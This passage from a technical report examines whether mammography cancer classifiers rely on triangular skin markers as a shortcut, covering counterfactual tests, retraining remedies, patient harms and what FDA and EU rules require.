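| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Pacemaker | 75% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Pacemaker | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain | 100% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Chest drain | 75% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Chest drain | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
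| Ruler | 100% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Ruler | 75% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ruler | 50% | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Scores changed more when the training association was stronger, as they should if the test works. The 75% rows are the most relevant to EMBED because they correspond to a likelihood ratio of 3, which is within the range estimated for triangles. However, the objects were far more common than triangles are, so the classifiers had more opportunity to learn them.

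The table also shows that removing a drain lowered scores by only 0.04 even for the classifier trained on a perfect association, while inserting one raised them by 0.22. A developer who tested only removal could have missed an extreme shortcut. When the pacemaker was uninformative, the average absolute change in score was still 0.12, but the increases and decreases almost cancelled out. The average signed change is therefore a better measure of reliance than the average absolute change, which partly measures disturbance from the editing.

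An editor can also change the disease along with the object. If most images with a triangle in the generator's training data contain a mass, the generator may erase the mass along with the triangle. The score would then fall even for a classifier that didn't rely on markers. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the steering classifier only on diseased patients, so that it couldn't use signs of disease to detect the object. A developer using EMBED could similarly train it only on non-negative images. That may not be enough, because non-negative images with a triangle are more likely to show a mass than those without one. The developer could also match the images with and without triangles on BI-RADS category and type of finding.

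### What researchers have done with mammograms

Rasal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the hand-labelled EMBED images, reduced to 192 by 192 pixels, and used it to remove the triangle and circle markers. The model first encodes an image so that it can reproduce the same breast. It then changes the triangle or circle label from present to absent, keeps the labels for breast density and cancer fixed, and generates the image again. By their measure, it removed 95% of triangles and 92% of circles from the test images.

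They tested the edited images with a marker detector, which no longer recognised most of the markers. They did not run a cancer classifier on the images, so their percentages do not show whether a cancer score would change. They rely on Schueppert and colleagues for the link between markers and cancer.

The editor would have three limitations in such a test. The detector used to check whether markers had been removed was less accurate at this small image size, so it may have missed some that remained. Stronger steering removed more markers but also changed the brightness of the image and the apparent density of the breast, either of which could affect a cancer score. The editor keeps the cancer entry fixed, but its causal graph doesn't include lumps, so it isn't constrained to preserve a benign mass under the triangle.

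To control for some of this, the developer can run each image through the editor without requesting any change and use the output as the baseline instead of the original. Any difference in score between that baseline and the version without the triangle then excludes the general effects of encoding and regenerating the image. The slower, sharper version of the editor takes about five minutes per image, so a test on 500 images would take about 42 hours for the removals alone.

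Another approach restricts the edit to a chosen region. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) erased lesions from images in VinDr-Mammo, a public Vietnamese dataset. They trained a diffusion model only on images with BI-RADS 1 and used it to fill in the box around each lesion, leaving the rest of the breast unchanged. A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience reviewed 70 edited and 30 real images without knowing which were which, and rated the edited ones only slightly less realistic. In a second review by six radiologists, smaller edits looked more convincing, so the method may also work for erasing skin markers, which are about a centimetre wide.

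Garcia and colleagues wanted extra training images and did not compare a classifier's scores before and after each edit. Their method is well suited to making control edits in ordinary tissue. A box would be the wrong shape for removing a triangular marker, because their model has learned only normal tissue and would also replace any mass inside the triangle if the box covered the whole marker. The region to fill in should follow the triangle's three sides and exclude its interior.

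No published study appears to have run the direct test on a cancer classifier with the markers in EMBED. Schueppert and colleagues compared different images, and Rasal and colleagues edited the markers but did not score the edited images. There is good evidence that the classifier's scores are associated with triangles, but no direct measurement of how much of that association the triangles cause. The paired experiments on ink, pacemakers and drains make a causal effect plausible, but its size depends on the training data, so it can't be estimated for EMBED from those experiments.

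### Checking the test itself

Before trusting such a test, a developer should check that it gives the right answer for classifiers whose behaviour is already known. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, did this for seven features that dermatologists look for in moles. Their generator has a separate control for each feature, and they measured how a classifier's score changed as they turned up each control.

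The controls also changed features they were not meant to change. Increasing pigmentation raised a second model's reading for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and its reading for a bluish-white veil, another sign of melanoma, by 7.2. A change in score after such an edit could come from either feature.

As positive controls, they then trained classifiers to each detect one known feature, to see whether the test would identify it. Their first attempt failed for the veil. They had trained the classifier on images with the highest and lowest veil readings, but these groups differed more in their blood vessels than in the veil, so the classifier learned to detect the vessels. When they paired images that were alike in every measured feature except one, the test identified the correct feature in all 16 classifiers.

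A positive control for triangles could have the same problem, because a classifier trained to separate EMBED images with and without triangles might partly learn to recognise masses. It is safer to paste triangles into randomly chosen images, so that the marker is unrelated to the tissue, and train the classifier to detect those.

Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which removes any real connection between image and label. These classifiers should have shown no consistent response to pigmentation, but 13% of the tests on them found a statistically significant increase. The significance test treated every edited image as independent evidence, although all of them went through the same classifier. Real melanoma classifiers responded to pigmentation about four times as strongly as those trained on shuffled labels, after adjustment for the spread of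 their scores, which is more convincing than a small p-value.

Retraining the same design from a different random start changed the response about as much as the margin of error calculated for a single classifier. A result for one trained network may therefore not hold after retraining, even with the same data and settings.

### A test protocol

1. Define the positive class, choose the decision threshold and set aside a test set with no patients from the training data. Exclude spot compression views, and check several hundred marker tags by eye in both the normal and non-negative groups.

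2. Divide the test set into four groups by label and triangle. Report the score distribution in each, and sensitivity and specificity with and without triangles at the common threshold. Calculate margins of error by resampling women, not images.

3. Calculate the AUC within images with triangles, within images without them, and for the aligned and conflicting sets. Do this separately for screening and diagnostic exams if there are enough images.

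4. Erase triangles from images that have them and paste real triangles, cut from other mammograms, into images that don't. Include normal and non-negative images in both directions. When adding a triangle to an image with a visible mass, try it both over the mass and elsewhere.

5. For every edited image, make a control edit of the same size in ordinary tissue and another version with a circle in place of the triangle. If the editor regenerates the whole image, use a regenerated but otherwise unchanged version as the baseline.

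6. Run a marker detector on the results, and ask a radiologist who doesn't know the purpose of each edit whether any finding has appeared, disappeared or changed. Exclude failed edits by a rule chosen before looking at the classifier's scores.

7. Run the same test on a classifier trained to detect pasted triangles and on several trained with shuffled labels. Retrain the classifier of interest from at least three random starts.

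8. Report the mean change in log-odds, with its sign, after subtracting the change from the control edit. Give removal and insertion separately. If the changes in score vary between women with a standard deviation of 0.15, about 400 women are enough for a margin of 0.015 on the average.

9. Count how many normal images with a triangle fall below the threshold once the triangle is gone, and subtract the number that do so after the control edit. In the bell-curve example, this would be 37 of every 100. Count also how many non-negative images fall below it, since these are findings that the classifier would miss if the staff stopped using triangles.

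## Training a classifier to rely less on markers

If tests show that triangle markers raise a classifier's scores, a developer can retrain it on a different selection of images, on edited images or with a different training objective. No published study appears to have tried any of these methods on skin markers. Schueppert and colleagues call for research on making classifiers more robust to artefacts but do not test a remedy, and Rasal and colleagues erased markers from EMBED images but did not retrain a cancer classifier on the edited images. The evidence for these methods comes from other shortcuts in mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of moles.

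### Leaving images out

The simplest remedy is to use the published marker tags to drop every training image that has a triangle. In EMBED this would remove only 2.8% of all images, but 7.7% of the non-negative ones. The classifier could then no longer learn the association, but without triangles in its training images it could not learn to ignore them either. Its filters would still produce large values at a triangle's edges, with unpredictable effects on the score. Dropping the images therefore makes sense only if the classifier will never receive a marked image in use, so the hospital would also need a marker detector.

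Training on screening exams alone removes most triangles, along with compression paddles and other signs of a diagnostic exam. Tsue and colleagues tested this on mammograms, though not for skin markers. Their original model used American and British exams of both types. For a second model, they drew cancers equally from the two countries, and cancer-free exams equally too, so that the country no longer predicted cancer. They then trained a third model in the same way but without the diagnostic exams. The AUCs were:

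| Test exams | Original | Countries balanced | Balanced, screening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US screening | 0.838 | 0.861 | 0.882 |
| UK screening | 0.892 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| US and UK screening combined | 0.945 | 0.920 | 0.905 |
| US diagnostic | 0.855 | 0.862 | 0.809 |
| UK diagnostic | 0.745 | 0.764 | 0.743 |

Dropping the diagnostic exams removed 2,617 of the 3,467 American cancers from the third model's training set, yet its AUC on American screening exams rose from 0.861 to 0.882. The gain is uncertain, because that test set has only 102 cancers and the 95% confidence intervals (0.818 to 0.898 and 0.844 to 0.912) overlap heavily. The fall on American diagnostic exams, from 0.862 to 0.809, is better established, so this remedy does not suit a hospital that wants help with symptomatic women. The combined AUC fell at each step while the American and British screening AUCs rose, so a developer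 who chose among the models by combined AUC would have kept the one with the lowest screening AUCs.

Restricting EMBED to screening exams also changes what the label means, because screening exams normally receive only BI-RADS 0, 1 or 2. If the developer keeps "above 1" as the positive class and leaves out BI-RADS 0, nearly every positive image will show a benign finding. To avoid this, the developer would have to count BI-RADS 0 as positive or use biopsy-proven cancer as the label. Some triangular skin markers would also remain in the screening images.

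### Balancing labels within marker groups

A developer can keep the marked images and change how much each one counts in the loss. The weight for each combination of marker and label is the number of images there would be if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number:

weight = (images with that marker status × images with that label) / (all images × images with both)

For normal images with a triangle, this is 11,246 × 301,416 / (398,458 × 3,769), or 2.26. The EMBED counts give these weights:

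| Images | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, normal | 3,769 | 8,507 | 2.26 |
| Triangle, non-negative | 7,477 | 2,739 | 0.37 |
| No triangle, normal | 297,647 | 292,909 | 0.98 |
| No triangle, non-negative | 89,565 | 94,303 | 1.05 |

With these weights, 24.4% of images with a triangle are non-negative, the same percentage as for images without one, so the marker alone would not help a model predict whether an image is non-negative.

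The developer must calculate the weights from the images used for training. Without the spot compression views, the likelihood ratio of a triangle could be as low as 2.7, and the weights for marked images would be 1.32 for normal and 0.49 for non-negative. Using 2.26 and 0.37 instead would overcorrect, reducing the weighted likelihood ratio to about 0.43, and the classifier would learn to treat a triangle as a sign of a normal breast.

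Even correctly calculated weights can overcorrect once the classifier recognises masses. The invented set of 4,000 images used earlier shows why. Triangles in that set often lie over visible masses:

| Image shows | Share positive, unweighted | Balanced by label | Balanced by label and mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and triangle | 86% | 49% | 67% |
| Mass, no triangle | 64% | 66% | 67% |
| Triangle, no mass | 39% | 9% | 18% |
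| Neither | 17% | 18% | 18% |

After balancing by label, marked images are positive as often as unmarked ones, but more of the marked images show a mass. A classifier that detects the mass can fit these weighted data only by lowering its score when a triangle is present. Women with a lump would then get lower scores than other women with the same tissue, which is arguably worse than the original fault. The weighting in the last column avoids this by making triangles equally common in every combination of mass and label. In EMBED, the developer could use the recorded descriptions of findings to make triangles equally common on normal images, non-negative images with a mass and non-negative images without one.

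Repeating the rarer images instead of weighting them has a similar effect on the loss. But to make all four groups in EMBED the same size, the developer would have to show the network each normal image with a triangle 79 times as often as each unmarked normal image, and the network might memorise the repeated images. Weighting also becomes less effective when a network fits its training images almost perfectly, because the loss on each image is then close to zero and multiplying it by 2.26 changes little.

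Even if markers are equally common in mammograms with and without cancer, they may not be equally common in the squares cut from those mammograms for training. Tsue and colleagues first trained their network on such squares, centred on the lesion for cancers and placed at random in breasts without cancer. If a developer did this with EMBED, the squares from cancers would often include the triangular marker over the lump, while the random squares would usually miss it. The developer should therefore centre some of the squares from breasts without cancer on a marker.

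### Adding positives from other datasets

Another way to weaken the association is to add positive images that have no triangle, and other public datasets have plenty of cancers. The drop in AUC that Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues found on Canadian screening exams shows the danger of this. Their Canadian dataset has only 149 suspicious exams among 5,997, and the added positives came from a Chinese dataset and an American one:

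| Training data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian only | 0.737 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| With Chinese positives | 0.644 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| With American positives | 0.640 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| With both | 0.620 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

The threshold was the same throughout, so the model with both sources missed 47% of the suspicious images, up from 34%.

Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the classifier recognising where an image came from, but one of their own results counts against this. They tested the models on mixed sets in which every foreign exam was positive. Recognising the source should have produced a very high AUC on these sets, but the AUC was only 0.648 to 0.653. Unless the sets contained few foreign exams, the classifier was not making much use of the source.

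Another possible cause is that the training batches contained too few Canadian positives. Each batch had 20 positives, and if the program drew them evenly from all those available, fewer than one in ten would have been Canadian. The classifier would then have learned mostly from obvious, biopsied lesions and little from the subtle findings typical of screening. The researchers also kept the main network frozen and trained only a final layer, so a fully retrained network might adapt better.

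Tsue and colleagues also mixed countries, but the AUC on each country's screening exams rose when they balanced the two. They had both cancers and cancer-free exams from each country. That kind of balancing is impossible with the Chinese and American datasets in the Canadian study because they contain no normal screening exams.

### Blanking, masking and inpainting

Tsue and colleagues erased all markings outside the breast to stop their classifier from using view markers. A program can do this by finding the largest connected area brighter than the background and turning everything else black. This removes the text "L MLO" because it is in the corner, separate from the breast. A triangular skin marker lies over the breast and is brighter than the tissue around it, so the program keeps it as part of the breast.

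To remove skin markers, the developer has to edit the part of the image that shows the breast. Covering each triangle with a grey patch hides its shape, but the patch then appears on 7.7% of non-negative images and 1.25% of normal ones. Its likelihood ratio is 6.2, the same as the triangle's, so the network can learn the patch instead. The developer could put the same patch on about 19,500 unmarked normal images, which would bring both classes to 7.7%. The patches should also be equally common on images with and without a mass, for the same reason as the weights.

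Inpainting, in which a program fills the gap with plausible tissue, makes the patch harder to see but may leave traces. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of shortcuts in medical image questions, includes retry instructions for an image editor that removes drawn arrows, circles and boxes. These instructions cover "faint ghost strokes", leftover edge pixels and the soft halo around a line. A network can detect such traces even when a person can't, so inpainted images also need control edits in both classes. The hospital must then erase triangles from new images too, or the classifier will receive an object that was missing from its training data.

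The greater risk is that the editor erases a mass under the triangle along with the marker. *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (2020) measured how replacing masses with healthy tissue affects a mammogram classifier. The AUC was 0.89 on the original images, 0.88 after inpainting tissue in healthy cases, and 0.83 after inpainting the masses. If the editor erased a mass from a training image, the image would keep its non-negative label but show nothing abnormal, and the classifier would learn to give healthy tissue a high score.

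Garcia and colleagues added 1,410 mammograms from which they had erased lesions to the training data as negative images. At a specificity of 80%, the sensitivity of their four classifiers rose by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, while the AUCs hardly changed. The small gain may reflect a shortcut. Every edited image was negative, so a classifier could fit those images by detecting traces of the editing, without learning anything about the missing lesion.

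Some methods protect the lesion and change everything around it. Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024), in *MaskMedPaint*, did this for photographs of skin lesions in which rulers went with melanoma. They compared blacking out the surroundings with repainting them in the style of the images from a second, shifted dataset:

| Training images | Accuracy, original test set | Accuracy, shifted test set |
|---|---|---|
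| Unedited | 0.930 | 0.146 |
| Surroundings blacked out | 0.671 | 0.385 |
| Surroundings repainted | 0.746 | 0.344 |

Both edits raised accuracy on the shifted set, though it stayed below 0.5, and both lowered it substantially on the original set. In a second experiment, on chest X-rays, repainting raised the AUC on the shifted set from 0.490 to 0.546, while blacking out lowered it to 0.459. Neither edit suits triangular markers, because leaving the lesion unedited would also leave the marker on top of it.

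### Adding markers at random

A developer can paste triangles onto training images regardless of the label, instead of removing the existing ones. This leaves the existing markers and the tissue under them unchanged, so it can't erase a marked lesion. It also gives the network many examples of triangles that are unrelated to the label. If the developer pastes a triangle onto a random 10% of EMBED's images, triangles will appear on 16.9% of non-negative images and 11.1% of normal ones, and the likelihood ratio will fall from 6.2 to 1.5. At 50%, it will fall to 1.06.

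*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) tested this approach on skin-lesion photographs. Black frames appeared on 26% of the malignant images that the researchers annotated and 5.2% of the benign images, a likelihood ratio of 5, close to that of triangles in EMBED. The researchers inserted frames and ruler marks during training, then measured how often inserting them into test images changed the prediction. For frames, this rate fell by a factor of 2.7 in one network and 57 in another. The benefit evidently depends on the network, so developers can't assume that theirs will improve as much.

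The pasted triangles must look real. If they all come from one template, or lack the blur and ghosting of real markers, the network can learn to distinguish them from real markers and keep relying on the real ones. The developer should cut triangles from many mammograms and paste some of them over masses. Pasting in pellets, circles and lines as well would prepare the classifier for hospitals that mark lumps differently. The method has little downside, except that the pasted lines hide fine detail. Of the remedies that need no new data, it seems the best suited to skin markers.

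Image generators make a more thorough version possible, in which each training image gets a twin that differs only in the shortcut. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, tried this with chest X-rays. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam. In their most biased training set, 81% of the images taken from back to front showed fluid, against 0.6% of those taken from front to back. They doubled each training set in one of three ways, then changed the apparent direction of every test image and counted how often the prediction changed:

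| Training images | Weakest association | Moderate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.593 |
| Rare combinations repeated | 0.214 | 0.307 | 0.468 |
| Random crops, rotations and similar changes | 0.088 | 0.263 | 0.655 |
| Edited twins added | 0.085 | 0.101 | 0.115 |

Training with edited twins kept the change rate at 0.115 when the association between markers and cancer was strongest, compared with 0.593 when neither method was used. Repeating rare images reduced the rate much less, perhaps because one of the rare combinations had only 31 images to repeat.

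Training with the twins showed no clear benefit on real images. The AUC under the strongest association was 0.703 without treatment and 0.712 with the twins, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The gap in AUC between the two beam directions was larger with the twins (0.071) than with repeated images (0.030). Xing and colleagues trained with one version of their generator and tested with another, so that a classifier could not pass just by adapting to one generator's edits. However, the two versions may leave similar traces.

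Small objects were also harder for the generator to edit than the beam direction. On a Brazilian dataset, it successfully added or removed a support device in 73% of images, as judged by a detector, and changed the beam direction in 87%. The editor by Rasal and colleagues does better on triangles, but its sharper version takes five minutes per image, so editing all 11,246 marked images one after another would take about 39 days.

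### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group of images can have a high loss with little effect on the total. Worst-group training, also known as Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest. For triangles, the groups are the four combinations of marker and label. In the marker-only model described earlier, their average losses are:

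| | Non-negative | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.41 | 1.09 |
| No triangle | 1.47 | 0.26 |

The lowest value that the highest of these can reach is 0.69, when every image scores 0.5 and the triangle has no influence.

Worst-group training needs a marker tag for every training image, and it can go wrong when a group is difficult for a legitimate reason. For example, some non-negative labels are based on an ultrasound, and nothing visible in the mammogram supports them, so training would keep concentrating on images that no classifier could get right. Müller and Berens describe the method in their 2026 benchmark but did not test it.

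They did test adversarial removal. A second classifier tries to predict the shortcut from the network's features, and training rewards the network for making it fail:

loss = label loss − λ × shortcut loss

The number λ sets how much the second term matters. Feature disentanglement instead splits the features into two parts, one for predicting the label and one for the shortcut, and adds a penalty when the parts are statistically dependent:

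loss = average of label loss and shortcut loss + λ × dependence

The methods differ in how they measure dependence between the two parts. Distance correlation compares the distances between images in one part with the distances between the same images in the other. Like mutual information, it is zero only if the parts are independent, but estimating mutual information requires training another network.

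Müller and Berens used handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans. In the training data, 95% of the images had matching values of label and shortcut, and in the hardest test set the association was reversed. For the chest X-rays, the label was fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex. For the retinal scans, the label was drusen (deposits under the retina) and the shortcut was an artificial filter. These are the AUCs on the reversed test sets, with the training time for the X-rays:

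| Method | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans | Minutes, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Rebalancing by repeating images | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did nearly as well as anything else, and distance correlation barely helped without it. A developer should therefore try rebalancing before a more complicated objective.

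The shortcut in these training sets was also stronger than the triangle in EMBED. A 95% match corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19, while the triangle's ratio is 6.2 or less. When Müller and Berens varied the shortcut's strength, the methods brought no substantial gain on digits up to a match of 85%, a ratio of 5.7, though several already helped on the X-rays at 70 to 85%. Their benefit at the strength of EMBED's triangles is therefore uncertain.

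Triangles pose a further problem for adversarial removal and disentanglement because a mass on a mammogram is evidence for both the triangle and the non-negative label. If training penalises every feature that helps predict the triangle, it will also penalise features that detect masses. This was less of a problem for Müller and Berens, who created the strong association between sex and fluid by selecting images, so a network could discard information about sex without losing much about fluid. Making triangles equally common with and without masses, by weighting or random pasting, before applying either method would remove most of this conflict.

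### When another shortcut takes over

Müller and Berens caution that a network may turn to another shortcut once a developer has dealt with the first. Tsue and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Balancing the countries made it harder to predict the country from the classifier's features but easier to predict the scanner model (the AUC rose from 0.669 to 0.723). Dropping the diagnostic exams then made the exam type harder to predict, but the country became easier to predict again (the AUC rose from 0.692 to 0.726). These increases may point to a new shortcut but don't prove there is one, because features can contain information that doesn't affect the score.

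In EMBED, the shortcut most likely to replace the triangle is another sign of a diagnostic exam, such as a compression paddle not recorded in the `spot_mag` field. After each retraining, the developer should therefore repeat the paired test with triangles and also compare scores between screening and diagnostic exams, separately for normal and non-negative images.

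## Deciding whether a classifier is fit for clinical use

Retraining can reduce a classifier's reliance on triangle markers without eliminating it, so a hospital has to decide whether the remaining error is acceptable. That depends partly on how staff use the score. An inflated score may lead to a needless biopsy at a hospital where high scores trigger further tests, while at another it may only prompt a second radiologist to read the exam.

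### How reliance on markers could harm patients

A woman is most at risk of a needless recall if doctors have already investigated her lump and found it harmless. Staff may still tape a triangular marker over the lump at her next routine exam, and a classifier that relies on these markers may then flag the exam. Being flagged matters less for a woman with a new lump, because she normally needs an ultrasound whatever the classifier's score.

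In an invented example, a hospital performs 10,000 exams a year, and 300 of them show a triangular skin marker. Cancer is present in 20 of the 300 marked exams and 60 of the 9,700 unmarked ones. A classifier that ignores markers flags 80% of the cancers and 10% of the cancer-free exams in both groups. A second classifier has the same rates on unmarked exams, but triangles raise its scores, so it flags 95% of the marked cancers and 40% of the marked cancer-free exams.

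| Exams | Cancers flagged | Cancer-free exams flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked, either classifier | 48 of 60 | 964 of 9,640 |
| Marked, classifier that ignores markers | 16 of 20 | 28 of 280 |
| Marked, classifier that relies on markers | 19 of 20 | 112 of 280 |

By relying on the marker, the classifier raises 84 more false alarms and flags 3 more cancers. Flagging those 3 is of doubtful benefit, because staff already knew about the lumps and would normally have ordered an ultrasound. The hospital might not notice the extra false alarms, because overall specificity falls only from 90% to 89%.

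A flag on a marked exam would also be weaker evidence of cancer than the radiologist might assume. Cancer is present in 16 of the 44 marked exams (36%) flagged by the classifier that ignores markers, but in only 19 of the 131 (15%) flagged by the one that relies on them. A radiologist who takes a flag from the marker-reliant classifier as independent confirmation of the lump would overestimate the risk by more than a factor of two.

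AuntMinnieEurope reports that, in Eugenio Alberdi's research on an older generation of detection software, a mark from the software made mammogram readers more likely to mark a lesion themselves. In 13.5% of recalls, the reader had recalled the woman for a lesion other than her cancer. Those recalls would count as successes in statistics that record only whether women with cancer were recalled.

If a woman has cancer but no triangle, the missing triangle probably lowers her score only slightly. In the marker-only model described earlier, the absence of a triangle lowered the probability of a non-negative label from 24.4% to 23.1%. A higher threshold could also cause her cancer to be missed. If the example hospital can investigate only 992 false alarms a year, it has to raise the threshold to offset the 84 that triangles add. Under the bell curves used earlier, sensitivity for unmarked cancers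 would then fall from 80% to about 79%, a loss of less than one of the 60 cancers.

The risk is greater if the classifier never learned to recognise certain masses well because a triangle usually identified them in training. This weakness would show up at a clinic that marks lumps differently. Here is the second classifier at three hospitals with the same patients:

| Local practice | Exams with a triangle | False alarms | Cancers flagged, out of 80 |
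|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles over lumps | 300 | 1,076 | 67 |
| Triangles over lumps and 600 vaguer areas of concern | 900 | 1,255 | 68 |
| Pellets over lumps | 0 | 992 | 64 |

The last row assumes that the classifier assesses tissue just as well without the triangle. If it flagged only 60% of the palpable cancers without the triangle, the total would drop to 60. The hospital that uses pellets would have fewer false alarms than the developer reported, and might take this as a good sign while the classifier was missing more cancers.

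### What product and trial documents disclose

None of this shows that any commercial product relies on skin markers. The classifier that Schueppert and colleagues tested is a research model that scores one image at a time, and most of the positive images in its training data show no cancer. Commercial products differ in both respects. For example, ScreenPoint Medical trained Transpara on biopsy-proven cancers, benign abnormalities and normal tissue, and the software gives the location of each suspicious finding, according to a summary from the FDA (2024), the US regulator of medical devices. Requiring a location should discourage a network from relying on objects elsewhere in the image, but it helps less with a triangular marker, which staff tape directly over the lump.

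The FDA clears such products as substantially equivalent to ones already on the market and publishes a summary of each manufacturer's tests. The summaries for four products cover implants and diagnostic exams unevenly, and none lists skin markers as a subgroup:

| Product | Intended exams or patients | Diagnostic exams in the tests | Implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara 2.1.0 | Screening exams | Included | Not listed as a subgroup |
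| Genius AI Detection 2.0 | Women with or without symptoms | No separate results | Separate test of 480 women |
| Lunit INSIGHT MMG 1.1.10 | Screening exams | Not stated | Not stated |
| Saige-Dx (2026 version) | Screening exams | Screening exams only | Tested in an earlier version |

ScreenPoint tested Transpara on 10,207 exams, 1,350 of them with cancer. The subgroups included ethnicity, age, breast density, and lesion size and type. ScreenPoint also compared 824 screening tomosynthesis exams with 3,931 diagnostic ones, although the product is for screening. The summary reports no deviations in any subgroup. ScreenPoint could probably use its existing exams to test whether triangular skin markers affect the results. If 2% of the 8,587 normal exams showed one, there would be about 170 to analyse.

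Genius AI Detection is the product for which triangular skin markers are most likely to matter, because its stated population includes women with symptoms. Hologic's *Traditional 510(k) Summary* (2024) gives no separate results for those women, but its results for breast implants are a good model for reporting on an artefact. The company tested the software on 132 women with implants and cancer and 348 with implants and no cancer. Sensitivity was 76% (95% confidence interval 68% to 84%) and specificity was 67% (62% to 72%). There were no paired images of the same women without implants, so these figures don't show how much the implants affected performance.

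Lunit tested its product on 2,412 mammograms from 28 US facilities. The summary released by the FDA (2026) gives an AUC of 0.910, a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 82%. Every exam had to include the four standard views, but this requirement doesn't exclude exams with triangular skin markers, which staff leave in place for those views.

DeepHealth's most recent tests of Saige-Dx included subgroups for breast density, age, race, manufacturer and lesion type, according to FDA documents reproduced by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics. DeepHealth also tested an earlier version on women with implants and on exams of a single breast, according to Innolitics' overview *Saige-Dx (3.1.0)* (2024).

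These summaries are short, and a manufacturer may have tested for an effect of skin markers without publishing the results. Instructions for use can add details. In a guide to Genius AI Detection, Hologic (2024) warns that the software's scores are not probabilities of cancer, even though they run to 100, and that an exam with a score of 0 may still contain a cancer. The score for an exam is the highest score of any lesion in it. If the software mistook part of a marker for a lesion, that one error could determine the score for the whole exam.

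Large trials provide stronger evidence of benefit to patients but little information about marked exams. The largest is MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with more than 105,000 women. Transpara 1.7.0 sorted their exams for reading by one radiologist or two and highlighted suspicious findings. ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* reports that this screening detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work than standard reading by two radiologists. The rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, was 12% lower, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026).

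The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, lists no exclusion criteria, so women with implants or lumps could take part. But these results are averages over all participants, and an effect limited to a few marked exams would hardly change them. The trial's workflow would also have reduced any such effect, because if a triangle had raised a score, two radiologists would have read the exam, as they would have without the software.

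Other studies exclude many of the relevant exams. The ISRCTN registry lists a British screening study whose first part leaves out women at symptomatic clinics, women with implants, and exams with incomplete or non-standard views. Its results may not apply to those groups.

### What regulators require

The US regulation for this type of software, 21 CFR 892.2090, requires manufacturers to test it on a representative set of patients, with enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance in each, with confidence intervals. Its examples include subsets defined by clinically relevant confounders and by how staff acquired the images. A triangle is arguably such a confounder, because it is associated with both the lump and the cancer, but the regulation doesn't mention skin markers. Manufacturers therefore have considerable freedom in choosing the subgroups. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted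 Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) gives more detailed but non-binding recommendations.

The regulation also requires the label to describe situations in which the software may fail or perform below its expected level. A manufacturer that found low specificity on marked exams would have good reason to disclose it there, but it could find this only by testing the software on such exams.

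These requirements cover testing and labelling but set no schedule for checking performance at each hospital after the sale. The general rules for medical devices require manufacturers to report adverse events and to correct faults through a quality system. However, that system depends on somebody recognising a fault, and a radiologist who recalls a woman with a benign lump is unlikely to suspect that the skin marker raised her score.

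The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to show that a product performs as intended and to keep collecting and reviewing data on its performance after sale. It does not specifically require separate results for mammograms with and without skin markers.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will add duties for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software. Manufacturers will have to examine their data for biases that could affect health and, where appropriate, state how well the system performs for specific groups of people. Hospitals will have to monitor the system according to its instructions and tell the manufacturer about risks they find. These duties do not apply to medical devices before August 2027, and the European Commission has proposed a later date. As of late 2026, hospitals in the United States and Europe therefore can't assume that regulatory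 approval included a test on mammograms with skin markers.

### Why performance changes between hospitals

Even a product with good published results may perform differently on local images. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined 28,278 screening exams of 22,626 women. A cancer diagnosis followed 324 of the exams within a year. The researchers tested the 11 best models from an international competition and an ensemble of them. The seven parameters they considered were machine version, X-ray tube voltage, exposure delivered, relative exposure, paddle size, compression force and breast thickness. After adjustment for several clinical factors, differences in these parameters were associated with changes of up to 10% in sensitivity and 5% in specificity.

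Some imaging factors affected the software and the radiologists differently. Each increase of one standard deviation in exposure lowered the ensemble's specificity by 4.5% but had no clear effect on the radiologists'. Greater compression force lowered the radiologists' specificity by 1.3% but had no clear effect on the ensemble's. Radiologists' difficulty with an exam is therefore not a reliable sign that the software will get it wrong. The study was observational and did not include skin markers, so it supports local testing in general but doesn't show how large a marker effect would be.

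Patients differ between hospitals as well. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York tested Transpara 1.7.4 before introducing it, because many of its patients had a history of breast cancer or a high risk of it. As described in AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025), the team selected four groups of 200 screening exams:

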